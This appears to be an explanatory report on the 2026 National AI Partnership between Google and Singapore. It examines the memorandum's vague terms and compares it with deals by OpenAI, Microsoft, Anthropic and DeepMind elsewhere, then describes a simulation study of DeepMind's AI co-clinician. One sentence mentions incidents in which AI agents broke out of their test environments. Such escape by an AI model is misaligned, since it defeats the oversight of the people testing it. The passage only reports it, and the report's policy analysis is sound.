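# The National AI Partnership between Google and Singapore

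## Singapore's AI strategy and Google's role before May 2026

The National AI Partnership is an agreement between Google and the government of Singapore to work together on artificial intelligence. Google and Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announced it on 20 May 2026 with four aims: using frontier AI to tackle problems in society, preparing the workforce, helping companies innovate and creating a secure ecosystem. Their joint press release, *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as an expansion of work that dates back to a 2022 memorandum.

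### Terms and agencies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as finding and filling in a form on a website, rather than only answering questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers can use to compare AI systems. The partnership rests on a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of what the parties intend to do together that is not usually enforceable as a contract.

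Singapore's officials use "public good" to mean benefit to the public, rather than in the economists' sense of something, such as street lighting, that nobody can be excluded from using. The government's *NAIS update* (2026), a revision of the National AI Strategy, gives the purpose of its AI plans as "to serve the interests of our people and improve their well-being". A service that Google sells to a hospital or a ministry can therefore count as AI for the public good, even though Google charges for it.

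MDDI makes policy for the digital economy, digital government, cybersecurity and the media, and it leads the partnership for the government. (Documents from before July 2024 use its earlier name, the Ministry of Communications and Information.) Three agencies do much of the practical work:

- The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) builds digital systems for the public sector, including the platform through which ministries use commercial cloud services.
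- The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), which dates from 2015, oversees national cybersecurity and helps to protect the computer systems behind essential services. It belongs to the Prime Minister's Office, but MDDI manages it.
- The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) develops and regulates the telecommunications, technology and media industries. It also launched AI Verify, a framework with which companies can assess their own AI systems against 11 principles of governance.

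### The national strategy, 2019 to 2026

Singapore published its first National AI Strategy in 2019 and started national projects in education, healthcare and security. Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister and finance minister, launched National AI Strategy 2.0 on 4 December 2023. According to MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023), its two goals were "excellence", which meant choosing a few areas of AI in which Singapore could lead, and "empowerment", which meant equipping people and businesses to use AI with confidence. Officials divided the work among ten "enablers", or policy areas, and set out 15 actions for the next three to five years.

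In its *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023), the Singapore government promised to raise the number of AI practitioners, such as data scientists and machine-learning engineers, to 15,000. It also promised to attract AI "centres of excellence", which are company teams that develop and deploy AI from Singapore. By May 2026 the government counted more than 70 companies with such centres. It reported good momentum on practitioners but gave no current number.

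Singapore's AI strategy starts from a limit that Wong (2023) stated in *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*: "We cannot compete with the major powers in assembling raw computing power." As prime minister, he said in his 2026 Budget speech, Singapore Budget's *Harness AI As A Strategic Advantage*, that the country's advantage lies in deploying AI quickly and responsibly, not in building the largest frontier models. Singapore therefore has to get frontier models from the companies that build them, almost all of which are foreign. It does develop smaller models. The best known is SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia from the national programme AI Singapore. The fourth version of SEA-LION builds on Gemma 3, which Google publishes for others to adapt.

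In the same speech, on 12 February 2026, Wong announced a National AI Council that he would chair. Its members include Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong and Health Minister Ong Ye Kung, according to the Singaporean news site Mothership (2026). Singapore Budget's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage* (2026) lists three tasks for the council, a committee of ministers: to direct the national strategy, to commission "AI Missions" in priority sectors, and to free up regulations and resources so that companies can develop and deploy AI faster.

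The National AI Missions are programmes to change whole sectors of the economy with AI. There are four:

- **Advanced manufacturing:** faster product development, and better control of factories and supply chains.
- **Finance:** detection of financial crime, tools for managing money, and new kinds of cross-border payment.
- **Connectivity:** air, sea and land transport, including air traffic management that can handle more flights safely.
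- **Healthcare:** support for diagnosis and clinical decisions, better use of hospital resources, and personal guidance for patients.

Together these sectors produced about 40% of Singapore's GDP in 2025. For each mission, the government plans to write "problem statements", which describe hard problems it wants companies and researchers to solve. It will then coordinate research money, regulation and investment promotion to support that work. At Changi Airport, for example, a new terminal will allow for about 50 million more passengers a year, but Teo (2026) warned in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026* that the airport also needs new ways to sequence aircraft and move baggage between terminals. Wong promised that every mission would have "clear objectives and tangible outcomes". The May update describes the purpose of each mission but gives no numerical target or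 deadline for any of the four, which will make their success hard to judge.

Josephine Teo, the minister who heads MDDI, published that update on 20 May 2026, the day of the Google announcement. She called it a "double-click" on the 2023 strategy, not a reboot. It keeps the ten enablers, renames one of them ("placemaking" became "ecosystem integration") and gives each a new priority. Unlike the missions, several supporting programmes have numerical targets or budgets. The government wants to help 10,000 enterprises move from experimenting with AI to using it routinely over three years. It also wants 100,000 workers to become "AI bilingual", its term for people who know their own field well and can apply AI in it. Public AI research and researcher training will receive more than S$1 billion between 2025 and 2030.

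MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) summarises the ten priorities. The table below lists them alongside the places where Google appears in the full update.

| Enabler | Priority from May 2026 | Google's part, as the update records it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Launch the National AI Missions and spread AI use among companies | One of five technology companies in accelerator programmes for 165 start-ups |
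| Government | Make AI a routine part of public service work | None named |
| Research | Build up both fundamental and applied AI research | A Google DeepMind laboratory; joint work on SEA-LION |
| Talent | Train "AI bilingual" staff and attract leading researchers | Senior research staff in Singapore |
| Capabilities | Raise AI skills across the workforce | None named |
| Ecosystem integration | Connect companies, researchers and agencies, at home and abroad | None named |
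| Compute | Secure enough computing power within energy and climate limits | Cloud credits and advice for companies, alongside Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle |
| Data | Open up data for particular sectors, with safeguards | Datasets for Southeast Asian languages |
| Trusted environment | Strengthen AI governance, testing and public confidence | None named |
| Leader in thought and action | Make Singapore a trusted place for international exchange | None named |

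Google is thus one supplier among several in the strategy, and the update does not mention the new partnership. The update credits OpenAI for the government's public-facing chatbot. The largest investments it lists are from Amazon Web Services, with S$23.5 billion in Singapore by 2028, and Microsoft, with S$7 billion by 2029. However, the gaps in the table do not prove that Google is absent. The update omits the AI services that Google Cloud has supplied to government agencies since 2023.

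### Google's work with the government, 2022 to 2025

On 23 August 2022 Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and software, announced a memorandum with the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group. The group, part of the Prime Minister's Office, combined a planning office with GovTech, which carried out the plans. MDDI's *SNDGG Partners with Google Cloud to Enhance AI Innovation in Singapore* (2022) lists three areas of work. Google Cloud and its sister companies would develop and test AI with agencies in sectors such as finance, sustainability and healthcare. Google Cloud would also train selected public officers in machine learning, and support the government's work on AI governance and ethics.

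Chng Zhenzhi, who directed the National AI Office within the group, said that Singapore would benefit from Google's expertise and investment and could be "a test-bed for Google's efforts to trial new solutions safely" before the company took them elsewhere. In 2022 officials called the memorandum the National AI Office's first AI partnership with a global technology company. The 2026 announcement called it "the first public-private AI partnership to enhance AI innovation in Singapore", a much broader claim that the 2022 announcement does not support.

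Nine months after the memorandum, on 31 May 2023, Google Cloud and the planning office launched the AI Government Cloud Cluster, a dedicated computing environment in Singapore for public agencies and researchers. MDDI's *Launch of the Artificial Intelligence Government Cloud Cluster* (2023) does not attribute the project to the memorandum, but both had the same partners, and the project matched the memorandum's aims on development and training. Agencies could rent machines with Nvidia's A100 chips to train their own models, choose from a library of ready-made models by Google and other developers, or build chatbots and search tools without writing code. Google Cloud also committed to helping GovTech design AI courses intended for 150,000 public officers.

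GovTech was the cluster's first user, and one of its teams was exploring Google's models for Pair, an AI assistant for civil servants. By May 2026, more than 73,000 officers used Pair each month, and over 80% of public officers had tried it. The government did not state in the update which company's models Pair now runs on, so it is unknown how much Google contributed to its adoption.

Another programme, AI Trailblazers, gave companies and agencies a controlled setting in which to build generative AI tools for their own problems. Google Cloud ran it jointly with the communications ministry, the planning office and Digital Industry Singapore, a government office for the technology industry. The 2023 strategy names AI Trailblazers as one way for agencies to get high-performance computing, so national policy already included a programme with a single supplier. EDB's *Strengthening Singapore’s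 AI leadership with Google* (2024), a report on the company's economic role, credits Google's "AI-powered products" with S$14.7 billion of benefits to Singapore in 2023. That total includes Search, Maps, YouTube and advertising, so it measures Google's size in the country and gives little indication of the value of its AI work with the government.

Google and Singapore cooperated on cybersecurity under separate agreements. In October 2023, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) announced one memorandum with Google and another with Microsoft, covering threat intelligence sharing, joint operations against cybercrime, training, and exchanges on new technologies (CSA, 2023). In October 2025, Google and CSA renewed their agreement as a memorandum of cooperation and gave AI a larger part in it. According to Williams (2025), in *Google & CSA join forces to boost Singapore cyber resilience*,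 the renewed version covers AI-driven intelligence sharing, joint operations against malicious activity, work on AI-powered security tools, and training for cybersecurity staff.

At about the same time, GovTech adopted Google Cloud Cybershield, a commercial product for defending a whole government's networks. It combines the monitoring of many agencies through a national security operations centre and includes advice from Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. Google has said that Cybershield should bring together scattered security data and make up for a shortage of specialists, but it has not publicly reported how many attacks the product has caught. The renewed memorandum did not give Google an exclusive position, since Amazon Web Services announced a similar one with CSA in the same week, according to Amazon (2025). By then, Google, CSA, GovTech and IMDA were also running a joint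 trial of AI agents, which had begun that August.

On 19 November 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, announced a research laboratory in Singapore, the last large step before the partnership. Lila Ibrahim, the division's chief operating officer, wrote in *We’re expanding our presence in Singapore to advance AI* (2025) that the laboratory's staff would include research scientists, software engineers and specialists in the effects of AI. She named two main lines of research: making AI work better in the languages and cultures of the Asia-Pacific region, and improving the core abilities of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. She reported that the division's regional team had more than doubled in a year, but did not give its size or the amount invested.

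Some of the laboratory's partners had used Google's research tools before it opened. Scientists at A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, and the National Neuroscience Institute used AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, in a study that linked Parkinson's disease to the immune system. Ibrahim wrote that the finding could lead to earlier diagnosis, but this has not yet been shown clinically. DeepMind and AI Singapore created Project Aquarium, an open collection of data in Southeast Asian languages. Commercial models often handle these languages poorly because developers train them mostly on more widely spoken languages.

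Yi Tay, a Singaporean researcher, leads one of the laboratory's teams on Gemini, so part of this frontier model's development now takes place in Singapore, although Google owns and controls the model. Microsoft's Asian research division also has a laboratory in Singapore, and on the morning of the partnership announcement Teo welcomed a new Nvidia laboratory for robotics and more efficient AI.

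## What the memorandum promises, and how it compares with similar agreements

Google and MDDI described the National AI Partnership in a joint press release, which is the fullest public account of what they agreed. Chng Kai Fong, MDDI's permanent secretary (its most senior civil servant), said the partnership covers several agencies and allows Singapore to deploy frontier AI "at scale". Most of the release, however, lists separate projects at very different stages.

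### The joint release, item by item

The table below sorts 12 items from MDDI's release by how firmly they are worded. "Done" means the work was complete by 20 May 2026. "Under way" covers statements in the present tense, such as "is developing". "Promised" covers "will", "planned" covers "plans to", and "under study" covers "is exploring".

| Item | Wording | Status | Public body named |
|---|---|---|---|
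| AI functions for teachers in Google Workspace for Education | "has enabled" | Done | Ministry of Education |
| White paper on a trial of AI agents | "discusses findings" | Done | CSA, GovTech, IMDA |
| Training for researchers in AI tools for science | "is partnering" | Under way | National Research Foundation |
| Running assistant for blind and low-vision athletes | "is developing" | Under way | SG Enable, the disability agency |
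| Wider work on AI in teaching, including teacher training | "are expanding" | Under way | Ministry of Education |
| Safety benchmarks for several languages and media | "is collaborating" | Under way | IMDA |
| Workshops on AI research tools | "will also host" | Promised | None |
| Work to turn laboratory discoveries into products | "will collaborate" | Promised | A*STAR |
| Training and start-up programmes under the name Majulah AI | "will continue to build on" | Promised | IMDA, for one programme |
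| Google engineers to help companies adopt AI agents | "will help" | Promised | None |
| AI tools on Google Cloud for A*STAR's staff | "plans to equip" | Planned | A*STAR |
| AI co-clinician | "is exploring" | Under study | Public health clusters |

The AI co-clinician, the project that Google and MDDI put first, has the weakest wording. It is Google DeepMind's research system for medical consultations under a doctor's authority. DeepMind "is exploring a collaboration" on it with the public health clusters, which run Singapore's public hospitals and polyclinics. The two parties named no cluster and did not promise a trial, so a hospital could decide against the project without anyone breaking the agreement.

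The two finished items are older than the partnership. Teachers already had the AI functions when Google and MDDI announced the partnership. The trial of AI agents began in August 2025, according to IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026). The trial tested computer-use agents, which operate a browser or computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing.

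Even the promises that use the word "will" commit Google to little that an outsider could measure. The company will "continue to build on" its Majulah AI programmes, but it did not say how many more people it would train. Its forward deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's organisation to build and run systems on Google's technology, "will help" companies in Singapore, but Google did not say how many engineers or companies would be involved. The workshops for scientists are the easiest promise to check, but Google gave no date for them.

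The two announcements differ on who is responsible for the planned item. According to the joint release, A*STAR plans to equip its researchers with tools on Google Cloud. Google's own post about the partnership, *Accelerating AI impact in Singapore*, says Google will equip them. This leaves unclear whether A*STAR is buying the tools or Google is contributing them, and neither party has said who will pay.

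Google and MDDI also mentioned "ongoing work" between Google Cloud and five other organisations: AI Singapore, GovTech, the National University of Singapore, the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency. The last two serve the defence and home affairs ministries respectively. The release does not describe any of this work, so the public cannot tell how far Google's role extends into national security.

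### Missing terms

The release specifies no sum of money, duration or performance target. Its only figures, in a footnote, are the numbers of people and organisations that had already joined Google's training programmes. By early December 2026, neither Google nor MDDI appeared to have published the memorandum or announced such terms separately.

The public does not know when the agreement ends, how either side can leave it, what rules apply to shared data, or whether taking part could help Google win government contracts. Such memoranda usually have no legal force, but the two parties have not confirmed that this one has none.

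The government set targets elsewhere, such as those for enterprises and "AI bilingual" workers in its strategy update of the same day. Google's training and its work with companies could contribute to both, but the release does not specify Google's share of either. In a few years, a reviewer will be able to check whether the workshops took place or a hospital trial began, but without targets will be unable to tell whether Google did as much as it agreed to.

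Indiplomacy, a website on international affairs, reports that Google had earlier committed US$5 billion to data centres and cloud regions in Singapore. Google and MDDI did not present that money as part of the partnership, so it should not count as something Singapore obtained through it.

### What Google DeepMind added on its own

In a separate post on 20 May, *Strengthening Singapore's AI Future* (2026), Google DeepMind wrote that it was launching new programmes in Singapore while also leading "a key pillar" of Google's partnership with the government. The post therefore covers more than the memorandum, and two of the programmes it describes do not appear in the joint release.

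One project is research on infectious diseases and pandemic preparedness in Southeast Asia, using tools such as AlphaFold and Google Earth. DeepMind and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, will support it as part of a $7 million contribution to Health for Human Potential, a coalition of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance. DeepMind did not say how much of that money would go to pandemic research or to Singapore.

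The other is an accelerator called AI for the Planet. It will offer mentoring and technical support to start-ups, research teams and nonprofits working in areas such as energy, water and agriculture. It is for the whole Asia-Pacific region, and DeepMind did not mention any grants, or any places reserved for Singaporean applicants.

DeepMind also wrote that AI could add S$3.3 billion in economic value by 2040 through faster research and development, but it did not explain the calculation. The estimate is for AI in general, so it is not a forecast of what the partnership will produce.

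DeepMind went further than the joint release on teacher training, saying it "will provide training" on Gemini for Education, its set of AI tools for schools. In the joint release, Google and the Ministry of Education "are expanding their collaboration", and the ministry is still evaluating how to use commercial products effectively. That wording leaves the ministry free to decide that some of them are not worth using.

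The pandemic research and the accelerator are Google's own programmes. The government did not join in announcing them, and MDDI has no stated role in running them.

### Singapore's agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic

Google and three other AI companies reached agreements with Singapore in 2026. The other three signed their memoranda between May and October, and each company's offer differs from Google's.

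OpenAI signed a memorandum with Singapore on the same day as the Google announcement. According to MDDI's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026), the company committed more than S$300 million. The agreement centres on an applied AI laboratory, OpenAI's first outside the United States. The laboratory will support the National AI Missions, which Google and MDDI did not mention in their release. OpenAI plans to expand its team of forward deployed engineers and technical specialists there to more than 200 roles "in the next few years". It will also train mid-career software engineers for this kind of work, run workshops for teachers and small businesses, and help to develop AI applications for public services.

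These numbers are less precise than they seem, although they make OpenAI's offer look much larger than Google's. OpenAI gave no timeframe for the S$300 million, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits $300m to boost AI skills*. The ministry did not break the sum down into salaries, software credits, training and other spending. If each of the 200 specialists cost an assumed S$300,000 a year, employing them would alone use up the S$300 million in five years. The 200 roles are the planned size of the team, not a count of new jobs for Singaporeans.

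Microsoft's memorandum of 12 June 2026, signed with IMDA rather than MDDI, is about safety. TechNode Global, a technology news site, lists the three areas of work as research on AI safety and security, information exchange, and a policy framework for "trusted access" to frontier models. In the third area, the partners will write a white paper on what government agencies and infrastructure operators need from frontier models and what the models' suppliers have to consider.

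The background was Anthropic's announcement in April of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic therefore limited it to selected organisations. IMDA argued that earlier access would help trusted partners strengthen their defences, as Lee (2026) reported in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. Microsoft was an unusual partner for this purpose. IMDA acknowledged that the company was not a leading developer of frontier models, but pointed out that it has its own model and sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud. Microsoft can help Singapore work out good access rules, but it cannot promise early access to another company's unreleased model.

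Anthropic signed its own memorandum with MDDI on 14 October 2026, when it opened an office in Singapore. The agreement covers safety, security and model evaluation, research on how people and companies adopt AI, and responsible use in business and government. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) lists planned technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. Anthropic also offered to help with skills and to share data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its Claude models.

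Anthropic did not announce a sum of money or a headcount. On the day of the signing, it advertised 12 jobs in Singapore in areas such as sales, marketing, recruitment and finance, according to *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026). Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, had already led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February.

Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, confirmed to reporters that the agreement gives Singapore no priority access to the company's frontier models before their commercial release (Young and Yeo, 2026, *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*). Anthropic is working to run its frontier models from within Singapore, but gave no date. Sellitto also said the company would share information about incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can", which leaves Anthropic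 to decide what is responsible.

| | Google (May) | OpenAI (May) | Microsoft (June) | Anthropic (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government partner | MDDI | MDDI | IMDA | MDDI |
| Money | No sum | More than S$300 million, no timeframe | No sum reported | No sum |
| Jobs | More engineers, no number | Technical team of more than 200 | None reported | No headcount |
| Access to models | Research tools and training; no mention of early access | AI tools for citizens, companies and agencies; no mention of early access | White paper on rules for access | No priority access before release |
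| Safety testing | Trial of computer-use agents; joint research on benchmarks | None announced | Joint work on testing methods, including in several languages | Exchanges on evaluation, testing standards and incidents |

Only OpenAI made a numerical commitment on money and jobs. Microsoft's large investment in Singapore, like Google's, is not part of its memorandum.

Google's agreement with MDDI places more emphasis on safety than OpenAI's and less than Microsoft's. OpenAI's announced terms are almost entirely about deployment and skills, Microsoft's are about safety and access, and Google's include both kinds of work. Google's safety items concern the behaviour of computer-use agents and the design of benchmarks, which DeepMind and IMDA are researching with MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems. The parties did not say that Singapore would examine new Gemini models before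 Google releases them.

The focus of the agreements moved from deployment in May to safety in June and October. Alarm about Mythos probably contributed, as did several incidents over the summer in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. But the companies also differ. Anthropic had worked with Singapore on safety since 2023 and might have proposed the same terms anyway.

No company publicly promised Singapore early access to its frontier models. Access became a political issue within weeks of the May announcements, when a US order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament, asked how the government would secure access against further restrictions, and how far behind the frontier it could accept falling. MDDI (2026) replied on 7 July that access to frontier models was "helpful for specific use cases", such as advanced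 research. Agreements with four suppliers may give Singapore more alternatives, but none includes a published guarantee of supply.

### Google DeepMind's agreements with other governments

The Singapore agreement is also part of DeepMind's programme of agreements with governments, called National Partnerships for AI. *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli, 2026) introduced the programme in February 2026 and described it as building on earlier work with the United States and the United Kingdom.

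DeepMind offers governments its models, research and expertise for use in science, education, public services and security. According to its page *Working with governments worldwide to benefit people through frontier AI*, it supports national ambitions that are "aligned to our company mission and principles". In practice, DeepMind and each government choose projects that suit them both, and DeepMind may not help with a national priority that does not interest it. The same page lists a scam-detection model that DeepMind built with the Singapore government, which the joint release in May does not mention. It also values the AI tools for the US Department of Energy at $40 million, so Google is able to put a price on such support.

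#### The United Kingdom

The British agreement is the most useful comparison because anyone can read it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the full text on 11 December 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) contains several terms that Singapore and Google have not made public:

- The agreement lasts 36 months.
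- It is voluntary, has no legal force and creates no financial commitments.
- Taking part gives Google DeepMind neither an advantage nor a disadvantage in competitions for government contracts.
- The parties may not process personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement.

Britain also obtained a stronger promise on access. Its scientists will receive "priority access" to DeepMind's research tools, and its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, will receive priority technical access to frontier models. At the time of signing, the department and DeepMind had yet to determine how priority access would work, according to the UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*. Even so, British officials can refer to a written promise if DeepMind gives another country's testers a model first, while Singapore's officials have no such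 public promise.

The AI Security Institute signed a separate research memorandum with DeepMind on the same day. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes joint publications, shared data and two early research topics. These are the economic effects of AI, and whether reading a model's written reasoning can reveal that it is pursuing the wrong goal. DeepMind also agreed to open an automated laboratory in Britain in 2026, where robots and AI will help researchers look for new materials such as superconductors.

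DSIT had already published a similar agreement with OpenAI, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). Publication is therefore possible with at least two of the companies that have signed memoranda with Singapore. Singapore may have good reasons to keep some details private, particularly on cybersecurity, but those reasons would hardly apply to the length of the agreement or a rule on fair procurement.

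#### India and South Korea

In India, DeepMind, Google Research and Google.org are working with the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, a government research funder, to give scientists access to AI tools and training. Google and its local partners will also build an AI assistant for a network of school laboratories that serves 11 million students, and add Gemini to two million textbooks. Hassabis and colleagues also announced a $30 million competition for scientific projects that use AI. Applicants from any country could enter, so the sum is not a payment to India. The announcement includes no work with a government body on safety testing.

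The South Korean agreement of April 2026 concentrates on research. In *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026), Google DeepMind promised an "AI Campus" inside Google's Seoul offices, where Korean academics can work with its staff. For the first projects, it is still "exploring collaborations" with universities and research centres in fields such as life sciences, energy and weather. It is also exploring internships for Korean students, and will work with the Korean AI Safety Institute on research and best practices.

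#### Common and distinctive elements

All four agreements include Co-Scientist, Google's system of AI agents that proposes and ranks research hypotheses. All four also include education or training, although South Korea's is for university students and jobseekers and the other three involve schools. The agreements with Britain, South Korea and Singapore include work with a public body on safety. DeepMind evidently has a standard offer and adapts it to each country's institutions.

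Four parts of Singapore's agreement have no counterpart in the other three announcements: the possible work on the AI co-clinician, the running assistant, the trial of computer-use agents with three government agencies, and the engineers for private companies. But the co-clinician is a global research project, so other countries may also take part.

A larger difference is that the British memorandum is mainly about DeepMind, while the Singapore agreement is with Google as a whole. The British memorandum mentions Google Cloud once, in connection with a possible version of Gemini for government departments. In Singapore, Google Cloud is central to the work with A*STAR and with companies. The more of a supplier's commercial business a partnership includes, the more it needs a clear rule on procurement. Singapore's ordinary procurement rules presumably still apply, but a sentence like the one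 in the British memorandum would make that clear.

### What each side gains

Singapore mainly gains expertise that it would struggle to build alone. DeepMind's staff can show local scientists, teachers and officials how to use advanced systems well. Agencies can also shape products while Google is still developing them. For instance, SG Enable will help test the running assistant with its intended users.

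The government also gains experience of regulation. By running a trial of AI agents with Google, its cybersecurity and media regulators could watch how the agents behaved before many companies had adopted them. However, Singapore has not announced any investment that Google agreed to make under the memorandum.

Google gains customers and a place to test its products. When teachers in every public school have its AI tools, many will learn to plan lessons with them and may be reluctant to switch later. Other technology companies also come to Singapore for its buyers. Randy Hunt, head of design at the software company Notion, told Fortune (2026) that Notion's first priority there was to meet current and potential customers.

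Success in Singapore would also help Google sell in other countries. In 2022 an official offered the country as a "test-bed" for Google, and in 2026 Ben King, who runs Google's business in Singapore, called the partnership a "scalable blueprint" for the world. A hospital group or ministry abroad may trust a product more if Singapore's government has used it.

Google also gains some influence over the rules. It wrote the white paper on computer-use agents with CSA, GovTech and IMDA, and IMDA presents the paper as a roadmap for governments around the world. This is a conflict of interest, because Google sells AI agents and has helped to write official advice on how to use them. The agencies' own findings and other companies' views limit the conflict. The three agencies were there to check the paper's conclusions, and Google was only one of more than 50 organisations that contributed to the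 latest version of IMDA's governance framework for agents.

Singapore carries more risk than Google. Google benefits from new users and the government's endorsement even if several projects fail. Singapore's benefits depend mostly on whether the projects improve care, speed up research or make companies more productive. Singapore therefore has more reason to want targets, which makes their absence from the release harder to understand.

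### Does a non-binding agreement change anything?

Supporters argue that such memoranda change behaviour even when no court can enforce them. They say an agreement gives one ministry the task of coordinating the others, leads a company to assign staff, and creates public promises that journalists and members of parliament can ask about later. Sceptics reply that companies and governments use memoranda to announce work they would have done anyway.

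The 2022 memorandum is the best local evidence for the supporters, because the AI Government Cloud Cluster followed it within a year. But the government could have bought cloud services through an ordinary contract. The agreement may have sped up the project, though it is difficult to show that the project would not have happened without it.

The 2026 release gives the sceptics more support. Two of its 12 items were complete on the day of the announcement, four were under way, and the Majulah AI item continues existing programmes. The other five could be new, though one depends on an engineering team that Google had already begun to expand. Negotiations over the memorandum may have prompted some of the earlier work, so this count does not prove that the agreement had no effect, but it does mean that not everything on the list can be credited to the partnership.

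Other agreements follow the same pattern. Before it signed with MDDI, Anthropic had already worked with Singaporean institutions on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output, in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. Britain's AI Security Institute had worked with DeepMind for two years before they signed a research memorandum, which did add specific provisions for shared data and joint publications. Memoranda seem to work best when they extend a relationship both sides already value.

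Legal force would not solve every problem either. The European Union's AI Office can by law demand documents from developers and request access to their frontier models, yet it has struggled to obtain that access, including to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Constantin. A regulator also needs the developer's cooperation and staff who can run the tests. But the office can at least insist that developers comply. If Google abandoned the co-clinician project, MDDI could only complain, and the wording of the release would give it little basis for doing so.

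The British memorandum has no more legal force than an ordinary memorandum, but it states how long the agreement lasts, who gets priority access and how the parties will treat procurement. Singapore and Google could improve their agreement by publishing the same details, without turning it into a contract. They could also add a date and a responsible agency for each of the five items that had not begun by May 2026.

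## AI for the public good in health: the AI co-clinician and disease prevention

When Google and MDDI announced their partnership in May 2026, their leading health project was only a possibility. By the end of October, Google had named one public hospital group that would test the AI co-clinician and another that would use its technology to help prevent disease. Most of the evidence for the co-clinician comes from Google's own studies in the United States. In simulated video consultations, it outperformed a rival AI system but did worse than primary care physicians. No results from Singapore appear to be public yet.

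### Triadic care

Google DeepMind's *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician* (2026) introduced the project on 30 April, almost three weeks before the Singapore announcement. DeepMind cited a World Health Organization forecast of a global shortage of more than 10 million health workers by 2030, and proposed "triadic care", in which a patient, a doctor and an AI agent work together. The agent helps the patient, for example by asking about symptoms, while the doctor keeps the final say on diagnosis and treatment.

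DeepMind presents triadic care as a hypothesis. The arrangement works only if doctors can check the agent's work much faster than they could do it themselves. A doctor who watches every conversation between the agent and a patient saves no time, but one who saves time by reading only the agent's summary may miss the agent's mistakes.

The co-clinician can answer doctors' written questions with evidence from guidelines and research, and it can talk to patients by live video. DeepMind tested these two uses separately and has said that its first research collaborations do not involve the video consultations it demonstrated. The video results are therefore for a use that Singapore's hospitals are not yet due to try.

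### How the co-clinician conducts a video consultation

Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, describe the video system. They built it on Gemini and Project Astra, Google's framework for assistants that process live sound and pictures. A patient on a video call expects an answer almost at once, but careful diagnostic reasoning takes longer. The researchers therefore divided the work between two AI agents:

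- **The Talker** speaks with the patient. It responds quickly, keeps the conversation natural and watches for signs such as laboured breathing or distress.
- **The Clinical Planner** reasons in the background and never speaks to the patient. It keeps track of the symptoms, the possible diagnoses and the questions still to ask, and compares them with clinical protocols. When the Talker misses something, the Planner sends it an instruction.

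One simulated patient had myasthenia gravis, a disease that makes muscles tire quickly. When the patient mentioned double vision, the Planner added a visual inspection to its goals, and the Talker switched from asking questions to examining the patient's eyes. The Planner also added a guided test of eye movements as a separate goal and kept it active for several turns while the Talker directed the patient's gaze one way at a time. When the patient interrupted to ask about a disease, the Planner added the goal of explaining it.

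### The simulation study

Physicians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and at Stanford University wrote 20 scenarios for the study, on conditions including asthma, shingles, depression and unstable angina, a dangerous form of heart disease. Ten residents, qualified doctors still in specialist training, played the patients. Shah and colleagues chose residents because imitating physical signs convincingly takes medical knowledge.

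Each actor played a scenario four times, in random order: with the co-clinician, with a version without the Planner, with OpenAI's voice model GPT-Realtime, and with one of three experienced primary care physicians. In this crossover design, the same actor presented the same illness to all four, so an unusually hard case or a strict actor should not favour any of them. A second actor repeated ten of the scenarios, bringing the total to 120 consultations, 30 for each of the four. The consultations took place between October 2025 and February 2026.

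The study was "interface-blinded", meaning the actors used the same screen every time. They heard a voice and read a transcript, but saw no face or avatar. They did not know which AI system they were talking to, but they knew when they were talking to a physician. Since the actors also gave the scores, that knowledge could have affected the comparison between AI and physicians in either direction.

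The actors used a checklist for each case, with items worth zero, one or two points in seven areas. In one scenario, a construction worker complained of back pain caused by an injured shoulder. The checklist gave points for asking which movements hurt, for guiding him through a shoulder test and for ruling out a heart attack. The table shows the average share of the available points. "Triage" means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where, and "red flags" are symptoms that may point to a dangerous illness.

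| Area | Physicians | AI co-clinician | Version without Planner | GPT-Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 92% | 92% | 57% | 55% |
| History-taking | 93% | 80% | 37% | 48% |
| Clinical reasoning | 90% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Communication and counselling | 92% | 75% | 32% | 35% |
| Treatment steps | 88% | 69% | 22% | 43% |
| Red flags | 87% | 67% | 18% | 20% |
| Physical examination | 73% | 51% | 9% | 18% |
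| **Total** | **85%** | **69%** | **25%** | **35%** |

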